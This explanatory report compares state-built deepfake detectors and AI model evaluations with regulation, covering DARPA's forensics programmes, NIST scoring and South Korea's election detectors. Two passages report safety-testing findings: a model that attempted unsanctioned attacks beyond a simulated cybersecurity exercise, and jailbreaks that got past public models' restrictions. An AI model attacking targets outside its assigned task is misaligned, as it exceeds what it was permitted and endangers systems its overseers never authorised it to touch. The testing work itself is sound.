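# State-built AI detection and evaluation tools as an alternative to regulating developers

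## What does it mean for a state to build AI tools instead of regulating?

Governments respond to the risks of artificial intelligence in two main ways. They make rules that forbid certain uses of AI or place duties on the companies that develop it. They also build technical tools that officials can use to judge whether a video is fake or find out what a new AI model can do. The United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea have all spent public money on such tools in the past decade, usually while at least some rules were in force.

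AFP's *AI disinfo tests South Korean laws ahead of local elections* describes how the country's National Election Commission checked for AI-generated material before the vote on 3 June 2026. Jung Hui-hun, a digital forensic specialist at the commission, ran videos through a detector that the state had developed. A detector estimates how likely it is that an image, video, recording or text is synthetic or manipulated. Another 19 monitors searched Instagram, YouTube and the online fan clubs of local politicians for more material to check. One recent find was a fake television report that a mayoral candidate had made *Time* magazine's list of rising political leaders. Such a clip is a deepfake if it shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Once the commission confirms that a clip is AI-generated, it can demand that the poster or the platform take it down.

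The same year, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. They wanted to know whether the model, when asked only to complete a cybersecurity exercise, would attack targets outside the exercise. They simulated the scenario so that nothing the model did could reach a real computer, and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what it would attempt without them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

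### Judging content and judging models

Jung's software checks content, while AISI tests models. A content tool checks a finished item, often after thousands of people have seen it, and the result applies only to that item. The number of items can be large. By 20 May 2026, the Korean commission had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts from the local election campaign, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). AISI tests far fewer things. In about its first two years, it studied just over 30 frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

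Election monitors and model testers also differ in the access they have. Monitors can watch a public video without anyone's permission, though they have trouble seeing into closed group chats. Outside testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer agrees or a law compels it. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test.

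Errors are also harder to define for a model test than for a detector. A detector's errors can be counted because a clip is either fake or authentic, and somebody could in principle find out which. A model test has no comparable right answer to check its result against. If a model completes 12 tasks out of 20, the count is probably right, but the tasks may have little to do with the danger that worried the government.

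### Where the tools come from

A state can build the tool in-house, but it must first hire people who know how. In June 2023 the British department responsible for technology had one AI researcher. By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical staff, according to its chair in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That team produced Inspect, a software library for testing AI models, which the institute released under an open-source licence.

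Funding research is the older route. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, ran two programmes on manipulated media, MediFor and SemaFor. A research agency does not police elections or investigate crimes, so others have to adopt what it produces. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* lists parts of the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, federal law enforcement and the health department as the intended users.

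The Korean case shows how easily a state can combine these routes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025) reports that the state's National Forensic Service and an electronics research institute developed the election commission's detector, Aegis, with a public research grant. A police university, a company that generates artificial faces and voices, and a film production company also took part. For the 2026 elections, the interior ministry deployed another detector, which combines the five best models from a contest of 268 teams, Digital Today reported.

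Buying a tool is, in theory, the quickest route, because a police force can license a commercial detector the same day. The force then depends on the vendor's account of how well the detector works, unless someone in government can check it.

A state can check AI systems that others make without building any AI product itself. The US Commerce Department has a centre for this purpose within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name follows the Trump administration's decision to rename AI "Super Intelligence" in official use, which TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) covered. The work NIST lists for the centre includes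 an agreement to support the evaluation of AI when federal agencies buy it, and assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the files and run them, so the centre could test them without asking the developers.

### The rules on the other side

Four sorts of rule come up again and again as the alternative, and they bind different people.

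A content ban forbids certain material outright. South Korea's election law, for example, bans realistic AI-generated campaign material in the 90 days before a vote, with penalties of up to seven years in prison. The ban applies to whoever makes or spreads the material and puts no duty on the developer whose model generated it.

A labelling duty is milder because it allows the material but requires someone to mark it as AI-generated, either visibly or in a machine-readable form. South Korea applies this rule outside the 90-day window. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that lawmakers first leaned towards labelling for the whole year, until one of them argued that fake videos were too hard to define in law and too easy to abuse. The law can place the duty on the person who posts a clip, or on the developer by requiring a model to mark everything it produces.

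Mandatory testing and licensing place obligations on developers. Under mandatory testing, a company must have its model evaluated before release or at set times afterwards. Under licensing, it also needs the government's approval. A country can drift into de facto licensing, where developers need that approval in practice although no law requires it. The British and American centres began with voluntary arrangements. AISI's early access to models grew out of an agreement with leading companies at a summit in 2023, and the official description of the American centre, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), refers to "voluntary agreements" with developers.

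### Substitute, complement, precondition

"Tools instead of rules" is only one of the ways in which the two can stand to each other.

A tool is a **substitute** for a rule when it achieves what the rule is meant to achieve. Matt Turek, who managed DARPA's programmes, compared detectors to spam filters. A good filter keeps junk out of an inbox whether or not anyone prosecutes the sender. Similarly, if a government publishes a test showing that a foreign model is insecure, buyers may avoid it without an import ban. Turek did not think that detectors would be enough on their own. He told the same audience that "we also need policy approaches", along with a public that is more sceptical of media.

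A **complement** helps enforce an existing rule. In April 2026, according to Asia Business Daily, South Korea's justice minister described an arrangement in which the forensic service's program identifies a deepfake and the election commission, police and prosecutors act on it. A commission official said staff were "increasingly dependent" on the detector because they could no longer tell many of the videos from real footage by eye.

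A state-built tool is a **precondition** for regulation when it supplies the measurement that a rule needs. Suppose a law forbids the release of any model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. Nobody can obey or enforce that law until someone has a test for the ability. Britain gave a version of this reason for building its institute, AISI, first. AISI's 2024 progress report warned that "premature or excessively broad regulation" could harm innovation, noted that the country had passed no new AI law, and described the institute's core work as building the capacity to assess risks and so inform policymakers. The institute's website still describes its research as a way "to enable advanced AI governance".

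To tell which relation holds in a given case, it helps to ask what the tool would still do without the rule. South Korea lacked such a rule in 2022, when some candidates used an AI avatar of Yoon Suk Yeol, then the president, to fake his endorsement. The election commission could do little because the law provided no punishment. Even if a perfect detector had identified the avatar as AI-generated, the commission would have had few options beyond warning voters. The relation can also change over time. A test used to inform ministers this year may be used next year to decide whether a company can sell its product, with almost no change to the software.

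### Counting a detector's errors

AFP reports that the Korean software is about 92 percent accurate, according to officials. A single figure like this leaves out a lot, as a hypothetical example with 20 clips shows.

Suppose 5 of the clips are fake and 15 are authentic. A detector scores each one from 0 to 100, where a higher score means "more likely fake". The fakes score 95, 88, 74, 61 and 30. The authentic clips score 82, 66, 45, 40, 35, 28, 25, 22, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 5 and 3. Somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a clip. The correct detection rate is the share of fakes it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of authentic clips it flags.

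| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Correct detection rate | Authentic clips flagged | False alarm rate | Clips judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 15 | 7% | 17 of 20 |
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 15 | 13% | 17 of 20 |
| 30 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 of 15 | 33% | 15 of 20 |

A lower threshold catches more fakes but also wrongly flags more authentic clips. The last column shows accuracy, the share of clips the detector labels correctly. Accuracy is 85 percent at thresholds of both 70 and 50, although the detector makes different mistakes at each, and it drops to 75 percent at 30. A program that never flagged anything would also score 75 percent, since 15 of the 20 clips are authentic.

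Researchers often want a number that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. To get one, they gradually lower the threshold from the top and plot the correct detection rate against the false alarm rate. The AUC is the area under this curve. In this example the curve is a staircase on a 5-by-15 grid, with one cell for each pairing of a fake with an authentic clip. A cell lies under the staircase exactly when the fake in that pair has the higher score, so the AUC is the fraction of pairs for which this is true. The fakes at 95 and 88 each outscore all 15 authentic clips, the one at 74 outscores 14, the one at 61 outscores 13, and the one at 30 outscores 10. That makes 67 pairs out of 75, an AUC of about 0.89. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. The AUC measures how well the detector ranks clips overall, but an election official still has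 to choose one threshold and accept the errors it produces.

### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. The tester sets the model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. Tasks that involve running code are usually done in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated so that the model cannot affect anything outside it. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) lists knowledge, reasoning and the ability to act autonomously among the things testers can score with Inspect. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), researchers tested whether models could break into a practice company network on their own, with no deliberately planted weaknesses. The safeguards were off, so the results measure the models' ability rather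 than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Other evaluations leave the safeguards on and attack them. In April 2024 AISI found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, worked on the public models it tried. Governments did not do this kind of testing when DARPA began its work on fake media.

### Main dates

- **2016:** DARPA starts MediFor, its first programme for detecting manipulated images and video.
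- **November 2023:** At a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading AI companies agree to work with governments on safety evaluations.
- **January 2024:** South Korea's ban on AI-generated campaign material before elections takes effect.
- **May 2024:** The UK institute releases Inspect.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- **October 2026:** The American centre, by now CAISSI, has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

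## What did DARPA's media forensics programmes build, and how well did it work?

When DARPA started MediFor, short for Media Forensics, in 2016, an analyst who doubted a photograph had to examine it by hand. That took time and expertise, while software for altering photographs was easy to get and learn. DARPA wanted a program that could work through a large collection of images and videos and pick out the ones an analyst should look at first. GovCIO Media's *DARPA Tackles Deepfakes With AI* covered a conference where Turek, the programme's manager, explained its design.

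### Pixels, physics and outside facts

Some of MediFor's detectors checked digital integrity, Turek's term for whether the pixels in an image are consistent with one another. A photograph carries faint traces of the lens, sensor and compression that produced the file. When someone pastes in part of another photograph (a splice), the patch carries different traces. One detector, listed in DARPA's *About Analytic Catalog* (2024), learned to spot optical differences between a background and a pasted region. It produces a greyscale map in which the brightest pixels are the most likely to have been pasted in.

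Physical integrity concerns whether the scene in the picture is physically plausible. Turek's example was a moving boat, which should leave a realistic wake. An editor who adds a boat to a photograph of a calm lake may blend the edges perfectly but still fail to create the right wake.

To check semantic integrity, the software uses facts from outside the picture. MediFor researchers started with photographs that had accurate times and locations, looked up the weather for each, and trained a neural network to estimate temperature and humidity from the pixels. An analyst can compare the network's estimate for a new photograph with weather records for the time and place given in its caption. This check could expose an old photograph passed off as new, even if nobody has altered the image.

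Each detector produced an integrity score, and a low score meant that something looked wrong. MediFor then used what it called fusion algorithms to combine the scores into one for the whole image or video, so that an analyst could sort a large collection and start with the lowest scores. A simple average would not have worked well, because many detectors are specialists. A detector that looks for traces of JPEG compression can't assess a file in another format, and the boat test is useless on a portrait. The fusion step has to allow for detectors that don't apply, and it should not let ten detectors that found nothing outweigh one that found a clear splice.

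MediFor also produced a tool for protecting particular people. GovCIO Media reported that researchers recorded how high-profile individuals such as the president move their heads and facial muscles, and that the software compared a suspect video with that record. This method doesn't depend on which program made the fake, but it requires plenty of authentic footage of the person, so it suits a head of state much better than a private citizen.

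### How NIST knew which pictures were fake

NIST tested MediFor's software in an annual exercise called the Media Forensics Challenge. Scoring a detector requires knowing the right answers, but Fiscus and Guan (2020), who both worked at NIST, call it "nearly impossible" in *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview* to work out afterwards what someone has done to a picture. The fakes were therefore made specially, and every step was logged.

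The Journaling Tool, a program from the contractor PAR Government, recorded how editors altered images. If an editor pasted a man from one photograph into another of an empty street, shrank him and blurred his outline, the tool recorded both photographs, the operations and the versions in between. It also helped to produce a mask, a map of exactly which pixels had changed. NIST therefore knew whether an image was fake, where it had been changed and how.

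Human editors made the most realistic fakes, but they were expensive, so NIST's partners also used scripts to produce manipulations automatically. For special studies, they generated many variants of the same image. One compression study used seven versions of each picture, most saved at a different quality level in one of two programs, to test how much ordinary re-saving interferes with detection.

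The logs allowed harder tasks than telling real from fake. In one, software had to mark the altered region of an image, and NIST compared the result with the mask. In another, it had to find the images related to a given picture among about two million others, then draw a tree showing which image came from which.

A test like this is fair only if the people building detectors cannot see the test data in advance. Guan, Ghorbanian and colleagues explain in *NIST Open Media Forensics Challenge (OpenMFC)* that a dedicated team made the data independently of the teams that built the detectors. In one kind of test, called "take-home", NIST sent out the files without the answers, and each team ran its own software and returned the scores. In a stricter kind, a team packed its detector into a container, which holds a program and everything it needs to run, and the evaluators ran it on data that the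 team never saw.

The exercise's main test set grew from about 4,000 images and 360 videos in 2017 to about 20,000 images and 2,500 videos in 2020.

### The 2020 results

Fiscus and Guan presented the last MediFor results in June 2020. The results came from a part of the data that NIST also shared with outside researchers, not the hidden part. The best image system had an AUC of 0.80 and caught 44 percent of the manipulated items at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. The best video system had a higher AUC of 0.92 but caught only 27 percent at the same false alarm rate.

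This is correct because the AUC reflects the whole ranking, while the share of fakes caught at a 5 percent false-alarm rate depends only on the very top of it. Here are two imaginary detectors that have each ranked 10 fakes and 20 authentic items, so a single false alarm is a rate of 5 percent.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes ranked above all 20 authentic items | 4 | 3 |
| Rank of the remaining fakes | 6 fakes, each above 13 authentic items | 7 fakes, each above 18 authentic items |
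| AUC | 158 of 200 pairs, or 0.79 | 186 of 200 pairs, or 0.93 |
| Fakes caught with one false alarm (5%) | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Fakes caught with two false alarms (10%) | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Detector B's one serious problem is that it scores two authentic items as more suspicious than most of the fakes. It catches every fake if the user tolerates two false alarms, but only three if the user tolerates just one, in which case A would be the better choice.

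The real video system must have behaved rather like B. If it caught at most 27 percent of fakes at false alarm rates up to 5 percent, that part of the curve contributes no more than about 0.01 to the AUC. To reach 0.92 overall, the system had to average about 95 percent detection over the rest of the range. It therefore scored a small group of authentic videos as more suspicious than nearly three quarters of the fakes. For an agency scanning large amounts of mostly authentic material, performance at low false alarm rates matters most, and the tool with the higher AUC was less useful at those rates.

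These numbers are outdated, partly because of their age and partly because MediFor's tests were mostly about editing. NIST broke the 2020 image results down by 17 kinds of operation, including splicing, cropping, resizing and blurring, and only one of them covered generative adversarial networks (GANs), the technique behind the early deepfakes. In a GAN, one neural network produces fakes, another tries to tell them from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. We can infer very little from the 44 percent figure about how a current detector would handle a video made from a text prompt.

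It is also hard to tell whether MediFor's detectors improved. Fiscus and Guan charted image and video AUCs from 2017 to 2020 under a heading about year-to-year improvements. In the later slides, Guan and colleagues caution that such comparisons are not "apples-to-apples" because the datasets became more complex each year. A detector could therefore improve and still score lower if the fakes improved faster.

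Scores also depend heavily on the mix of items in the test. In 2020 one image system had an AUC of 0.81 across all manipulations and 0.97 on those that involved social media processing. If NIST had filled the test with manipulations of the second kind, the same detector would have had a much higher headline score.

### From altered pixels to false stories

DARPA began MediFor's successor, SemaFor (Semantic Forensics), in 2020 because it expected purely statistical detectors to fall behind. According to the programme's web page, *SemaFor*, a forger with a little more data or computing power can often fool a detector that relies on statistical fingerprints. Generators at the time made errors of meaning, such as giving a face mismatched earrings. DARPA thought these errors favoured the defender, who needs to find only one to expose a forgery.

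I would put less weight on that argument than DARPA did.

Authentic material contains oddities too, such as people wearing mismatched earrings. If a system runs 20 independent checks and each wrongly flags 1 percent of authentic items, about 18 percent of authentic items will fail at least one check. In *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Turek (2019) asked them to plan for a version of this problem, in which software misreads a photograph or recording and then finds a contradiction that isn't there.

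Turek used an invented news story to explain the programme's three tasks. The text, bylined Bob Smith of NewsWire, describes a vast, violent crowd at the US Capitol protesting on a rainy spring day against cuts to Social Security. It comes with a photograph, a video and an audio clip of a speaker thanking a cheering crowd for turning out on a beautiful spring day.

Detection means deciding whether someone has falsified the story, here by comparing its parts. All the parts are consistent with a protest, but the pictures and sound don't fit a violent one, and the speaker and the reporter disagree about the weather. Attribution means checking the claimed source. The story is credited to Bob Smith and NewsWire, but Smith normally writes about technology, the vocabulary suggests another author, and NewsWire normally uses images differently.

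Characterisation is the most ambitious task, because the software has to judge whether the falsification was malicious. In Turek's example, the contradictions, the unsupported word "violent" and the failed attempt to pass as a credible outlet all count as evidence of malice. This evidence is circumstantial, because the files don't record the author's intent and a satirist imitating a news agency could produce several of the same signs.

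DARPA set targets that became stricter over four years. In the first phase, detectors had to catch 80 percent of falsified items with a 10 percent false alarm rate. By the third phase, they had to catch 90 percent with a 5 percent false alarm rate. MediFor's best image system had caught about half that share at the same false alarm rate, though on different material. The software also had to rank items by how malicious they seemed, so that an intelligence analyst or a police officer would see the worst first. The required accuracy for this ranking rose from 70 to 85 percent.

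When DARPA (2021) announced the research teams, it warned that entirely fabricated news stories with embedded photographs and videos might soon appear. GovConWire listed Kitware, SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley, as leaders of the teams building the algorithms. Lockheed Martin was to assemble a prototype, while other teams, including NVIDIA and New York University, studied the threat and devised new challenges. DARPA barred whoever ran the evaluation from building the detectors or the prototype, to avoid a conflict of interest.

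SemaFor's results are much less clear than its plans. In *Synthetic Media in the Information Battlespace*, Cassani and Bautista report on 111 evaluation tasks covering text, images, audio and video. Both work at Aptima, a defence research company, where Cassani led SemaFor's testing. They found both strengths and vulnerabilities, and concluded that analysts need tools that explain their verdicts and take context into account. That conclusion does not establish whether any detector reached a 90 percent detection rate at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

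Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) note in *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* that only SemaFor's own teams could take part in its evaluations. They used two of the programme's audio detectors to set the difficulty of a public contest, choosing material on which both had a balanced accuracy of 0.83. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of authentic items correctly passed. Because the organisers chose the 0.83 figure, it does not measure how good the detectors were. MediFor left a clearer public record, thanks to NIST.

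### Handing the tools over

As SemaFor neared its end, DARPA tried to get others to carry on the work. It announced an open catalogue of the programme's software and a series of public contests, and called on companies, media organisations, researchers and policymakers to help develop and deploy defences (DARPA, 2024).

One tool in the catalogue assumes that a news article comes from one of 30 outlets and identifies which one by how the site compresses its images. Others detect cloned voices, faces from particular generators, or tweets written by a language model. DARPA promised to add software as it matured, but in August 2026 the page's last listed update was still 19 March 2024, and four of the audio entries still listed their source code as coming soon.

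Some of the tools in the catalogue were already dated when they were released. One image detector was trained on images from generators that predate diffusion models, the type behind many later image generators. One text detector covers language models only up to GPT-3.5. Researchers can retrain the text detector on newer models, which makes the catalogue useful to them, but a newsroom without machine-learning staff would struggle to do so.

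The contests were called AI FORCE (AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations). DARPA planned to publish new tasks every four weeks, which suits a field where generators change fast. The third challenge was *Avatar Attribution Synthetic Talking-Head Videos* and the fourth was *Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Audio*.

SemaFor ended in September 2024. According to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the agency signed a research agreement in March 2025 with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI), part of the non-profit UL Research Institutes. DSRI took over AI FORCE and agreed to announce results and award research grants at academic conferences.

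*Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate video contest that DSRI also sponsored, in 2025. The contest kept NIST's stricter approach, in which teams submitted their software and the organisers ran it on videos that no entrant had seen. The best entry, from the University of Naples Federico II, had an AUC of 0.93, but no entry was usable at false alarm rates below 1 percent. Researchers in Naples had helped to build one of MediFor's noise-fingerprint detectors six years earlier, so expertise from MediFor outlasted the programme and some of its software.

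In May 2025, Aptima announced that DARPA had hired it to commercialise reliable media forensics and make it available to users (Aptima, 2025). According to Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge*, the work involves finding viable markets, building prototypes that function outside military settings, and planning how to approach government, civil society and business.

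Aptima tested the tools, so it knows their weaknesses better than almost anyone. But while DARPA kept evaluators and builders apart during SemaFor, Aptima now has a commercial interest in the tools it evaluated, so a buyer would be wise to seek an independent evaluation.

### What the money bought

The programmes were small by DARPA's standards. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020) puts MediFor's funding at $17.5 million in the 2019 fiscal year and $5.3 million in 2020. SemaFor received $9.7 million in 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2021). An update a month later puts SemaFor's funding at $19.7 million for 2021 and the request for 2022 at $23.4 million (Congressional Research Service, 2021).

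DARPA's 2024 request for SemaFor was $18 million, $4 million less than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023). If Congress granted the 2022 and 2024 requests in full, SemaFor cost about $93 million over five years. DARPA's whole budget was about $4.1 billion in 2024 alone. One of the larger traceable parts of the SemaFor spending is a $4.85 million contract with Systems & Technology Research from August 2020, recorded in SAM Daily's *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024). Researchers at that company later organised the audio and video contests.

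There is less evidence of everyday use. Turek spoke of working closely with government partners, and in 2025 DARPA said that it had been "actively transitioning" SemaFor's technology to the US government, but its announcement did not name an agency that had put a tool into service. In April 2023, well over a year after MediFor had finished, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the programme's technology was "expected to transition" to military commands and intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies rarely publicise the software they use, so some of them may well use it, but the public cannot judge how often or with what results.

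News organisations were also at an early stage with these tools. DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024) includes a case study of a programme working with "a major news outlet" and a company with links to Hollywood. The slides do not name the programme, but they describe its technology in the same words DARPA uses for SemaFor. In November 2024 the partners were still holding workshops to assess possible commercial uses.

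The same slides contain a plausible explanation for the slow progress. DARPA's research teams most value technology, the military mission and research contributions, whereas private investors look first at the team, the business model and the product. A detector that wins a research evaluation still needs an interface, customer support and someone accountable for its mistakes.

Upkeep is probably the bigger obstacle. A DARPA programme ends on a set date, but its detectors start becoming outdated as soon as new generators come out. Turek's 2019 briefing listed making the algorithms easy to update after the hand-over as one of the technical challenges. Even if updates are easy, somebody needs a budget to make them every year, and the neglected catalogue suggests that the tools would otherwise be left to go out of date. The AI FORCE contest continued to supply new research problems, but it did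 not maintain agencies' software.

DARPA's approach worked better for measurement. By mid-2020 NIST had given its datasets to about 140 organisations and published its scoring software for anyone to use. It continued an open version of the challenge after MediFor ended. This gave researchers a neutral test in a field where, as Guan and colleagues point out, developers' own results may not reflect real-world performance. A regulator that wanted to set a minimum standard for detectors would first need a test of this kind, which makes this part of MediFor a precondition for regulation.

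The detectors were a poor substitute for regulation because they placed no duty on anyone who made or spread a fake, and platforms could ignore them without penalty. In its 2023 briefing, the Congressional Research Service still listed whether to require social media platforms to authenticate or label content as an open question for Congress. Without such a duty, DARPA had to find users who wanted a detector for their own reasons and would pay to keep it current.

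## What did South Korea's deepfake detector add to its election ban?

South Korea's election law bans certain AI-generated material, and the National Election Commission needs some way to recognise it. The country's detector therefore had a user before it was built, whereas DARPA had to look for users after building its detectors.

The National Assembly passed the ban in December 2023 as Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. It is separate from the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI. From 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may make, edit, spread, show or post AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning if the result is hard to tell from reality. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it as AI-generated. People who break the ban face prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won, according to Open Net (2025), a digital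 rights group that has asked the Constitutional Court to strike the ban down.

### Why lawmakers went further than labels

South Korea had already tried labels before the 2022 elections, when the election commission announced that campaigners could use deepfakes if they marked them as such and avoided falsehood and defamation, according to the legal news site 한국법률일보. The election law contained no penalties for breaking these conditions, so the commission could do little about the fake endorsements by Yoon's avatar that year.

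A National Assembly committee took up election deepfakes in November 2023. Its members discussed how AI could make campaigns cheaper, Korea JoongAng Daily reported, and favoured labelling until Jang Dong-hyeok, who later led the People Power Party, warned about definitions and abuse. The committee considered California's 60-day restriction, but based the length of its 90-day ban on a Korean rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work shortly before an election.

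A ban also needs a definition of a fake video, so the difficulty of defining one is an odd argument for a ban. But the ban does spare officials the harder judgement, required under the 2022 guidance, of whether a labelled deepfake was false or defamatory. In the last 90 days before a vote, Article 82-8 makes a true and clearly labelled deepfake as illegal as a false one, so it matters much more whether AI made a clip, which is what a detector is built to determine.

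Software cannot settle every legal question under the ban. The National Election Commission's *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook on election law, explains how the article applies. Ordinary retouching by hand in a program such as Photoshop isn't covered, but an edit that uses the program's AI features may be. Text alone isn't covered, even if a chatbot wrote it. A cartoon with a candidate's voice can be covered if viewers might think the whole situation is real. The clip must also be campaign material, so a legislator may use a deepfake to report on her work, and anyone may use one to encourage voting, as long as it favours no party or candidate.

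Under the casebook, a clip can count as "hard to tell from reality" even if someone could spot the fake by studying it closely or by knowing about deepfakes. The commission doesn't need a detector for a clip that a trained monitor can recognise as AI-generated within seconds, but the ban still applies to it if an ordinary voter might be fooled.

### The police software, Aegis and the ministry's model

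The police were the first to have a detector. In March 2024, a month before a general election, the generative AI company DeepBrain AI (2024) announced detection software it had introduced with the National Police Agency. The software was trained on 5.2 million items, 1 million of them Korean. Biometric Update's *Deepfakes proliferate across Asia during busy election year* reports that all 5.2 million came from about 5,400 Koreans, but the company's lower figure for Korean items is probably right. The Korean data mattered because an earlier model had been trained on Western data, and detectors often do worse on faces and voices unlike those they were trained on.

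The police program took 5 to 10 minutes to analyze each video and had about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fake. Police said they would use its results to guide investigations and not as direct evidence, which is sensible given how many fakes it misses.

Aegis followed in April 2025. The National Forensic Service had begun the research a year earlier, in a project organised by the Korea Electronics Technology Institute. The developers wanted Aegis to catch fakes made by diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. Diffusion models leave fewer of the visible distortions that the older GANs often produced, so a detector trained to look for GAN errors can easily miss their output. The forensic service also told Korea JoongAng Daily that it was equipping Aegis to analyse whether someone had made a clip with malicious intent. DARPA had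 set SemaFor the same task, which is difficult because it means inferring motives from a file.

In July 2025 the interior ministry announced an "AI Deepfake Analysis Model" that it and the forensic service had completed in April. According to Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025), the developers used about 690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio items, some from open datasets and some they produced themselves. The model estimates the probability that a file is synthetic and shows how the degree of manipulation changes during a recording. The developers also designed it for files that have lost data through repeated uploading and downloading, as social media clips usually have.

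The ministry presented a detector for the local elections in March 2026.

| Detector | Developers | Training data | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police software, 2024 | National Police Agency and DeepBrain AI | 5.2 million items | About 80% detection |
| Aegis, 2025 | National Forensic Service, Korea Electronics Technology Institute and partners | No figure | "High accuracy", without a number |
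| Ministry model, 2025 | Interior ministry and National Forensic Service | About 2.31 million items | No figure |
| Ministry model, 2026 | Interior ministry and National Forensic Service | No figure | About 92% accuracy |

It is not clear whether Aegis and the ministry's 2025 model are the same system. The forensic service worked on both, both were ready in April 2025, and the election commission used both in that year's presidential election. The service is part of the interior ministry, so the ministry may have announced Aegis under a plainer name. But the ministry's announcement, as Financial News reported it, mentions neither the name Aegis nor the electronics institute, and the press account of Aegis lists several partners without mentioning the ministry's project.

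The ministry's 2026 model appears to be a different system from Aegis. Digital Today described it as a combination of the five best models from a public contest, and the forensic service did not develop Aegis that way. Korea JoongAng Daily still named Aegis as the commission's program in May 2026, two months after the ministry presented its model. The commission had said a year earlier that it checked Aegis's results against other models, so it may well have used both. Until the government explains how the two are connected, the 92 percent accuracy figure should be attributed only to the ministry's model, which leaves Aegis without an accuracy figure.

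### One clip, three stages

The commission checks a suspicious clip in three stages. Suppose that in May 2026 someone posts an Instagram video in which a mayoral candidate seems to tell a crowd that she will close the city's hospital. A monitor finds it by searching for her name.

In the first stage, which the commission calls visual and auditory detection, the monitor watches and listens to the video. The monitor can identify a fake without software if the candidate's lips don't match her words or the lettering on a banner is garbled, but in this case nothing looks wrong.

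The clip then goes to the second stage, program detection, where staff run it through Aegis and perhaps another model. A detector like the ministry's could give a low probability of manipulation for most of the speech and a high one for the eight seconds about the hospital, which would suggest that somebody had altered part of a genuine recording. The other model might give the same eight seconds a much lower score.

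In the third stage, AI experts make the judgement. They can weigh the two scores against each other and look for an original recording of the speech. Because people make the final decision on a difficult clip, the commission can avoid repeating a detector's mistake if the experts are willing to disagree with the software.

Staff must still decide whether the clip breaks the law. This one plainly does, because it uses realistic AI-generated speech against a candidate two weeks before a vote. The commission can ask Instagram to delete the clip. It can also warn the person who posted it or, in a serious case, file a criminal complaint.

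This order of work makes the detector's contribution hard to measure. The software is used only on clips that people could not judge by eye, but the commission's totals combine those with the obvious fakes. The totals also exclude authentic clips that the software helped to clear, although preventing the deletion of genuine videos is one of the more useful things a detector can do.

### The 2026 model and its 92 percent

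Ahn (2026), in *Over 10,000 ‘AI·deepfake illegal election materials’ proliferated during the presidential election*, writes that the ministry's newer model analyses a video in two ways at once. Global analysis examines the video's overall flow, while local analysis checks particular areas, such as the face, for traces of manipulation.

Face swaps and fully generated videos call for different checks. If someone has put a candidate's face on an actor's body, most of each frame is genuine footage, so an analysis of the whole video may find little wrong, but the edge of the face may be distorted. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*, the forensic service used the 2025 model to find this kind of distortion in a sex-crime case where someone had added a person's face to a nude image. If AI has generated the entire scene, there is no join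 between real and fake. Analyzing the whole video has a better chance of detecting these fakes, because people or objects may change implausibly from one moment to the next.

The ministry reported a detection accuracy of about 92 percent in validation. Like the 85 percent in the 20-clip example, this figure is compatible with very different errors. On a test split evenly between fakes and authentic clips, a detector could reach it by catching 99 percent of the fakes and wrongly flagging 15 percent of the authentic clips, or by catching 85 percent and wrongly flagging 1 percent. An election official would have good reason to prefer the second, since every false alarm puts a voter's genuine video at risk of deletion. The ministry may instead have meant that the model caught 92 percent of the fakes, in which case the figure does not measure false alarms.

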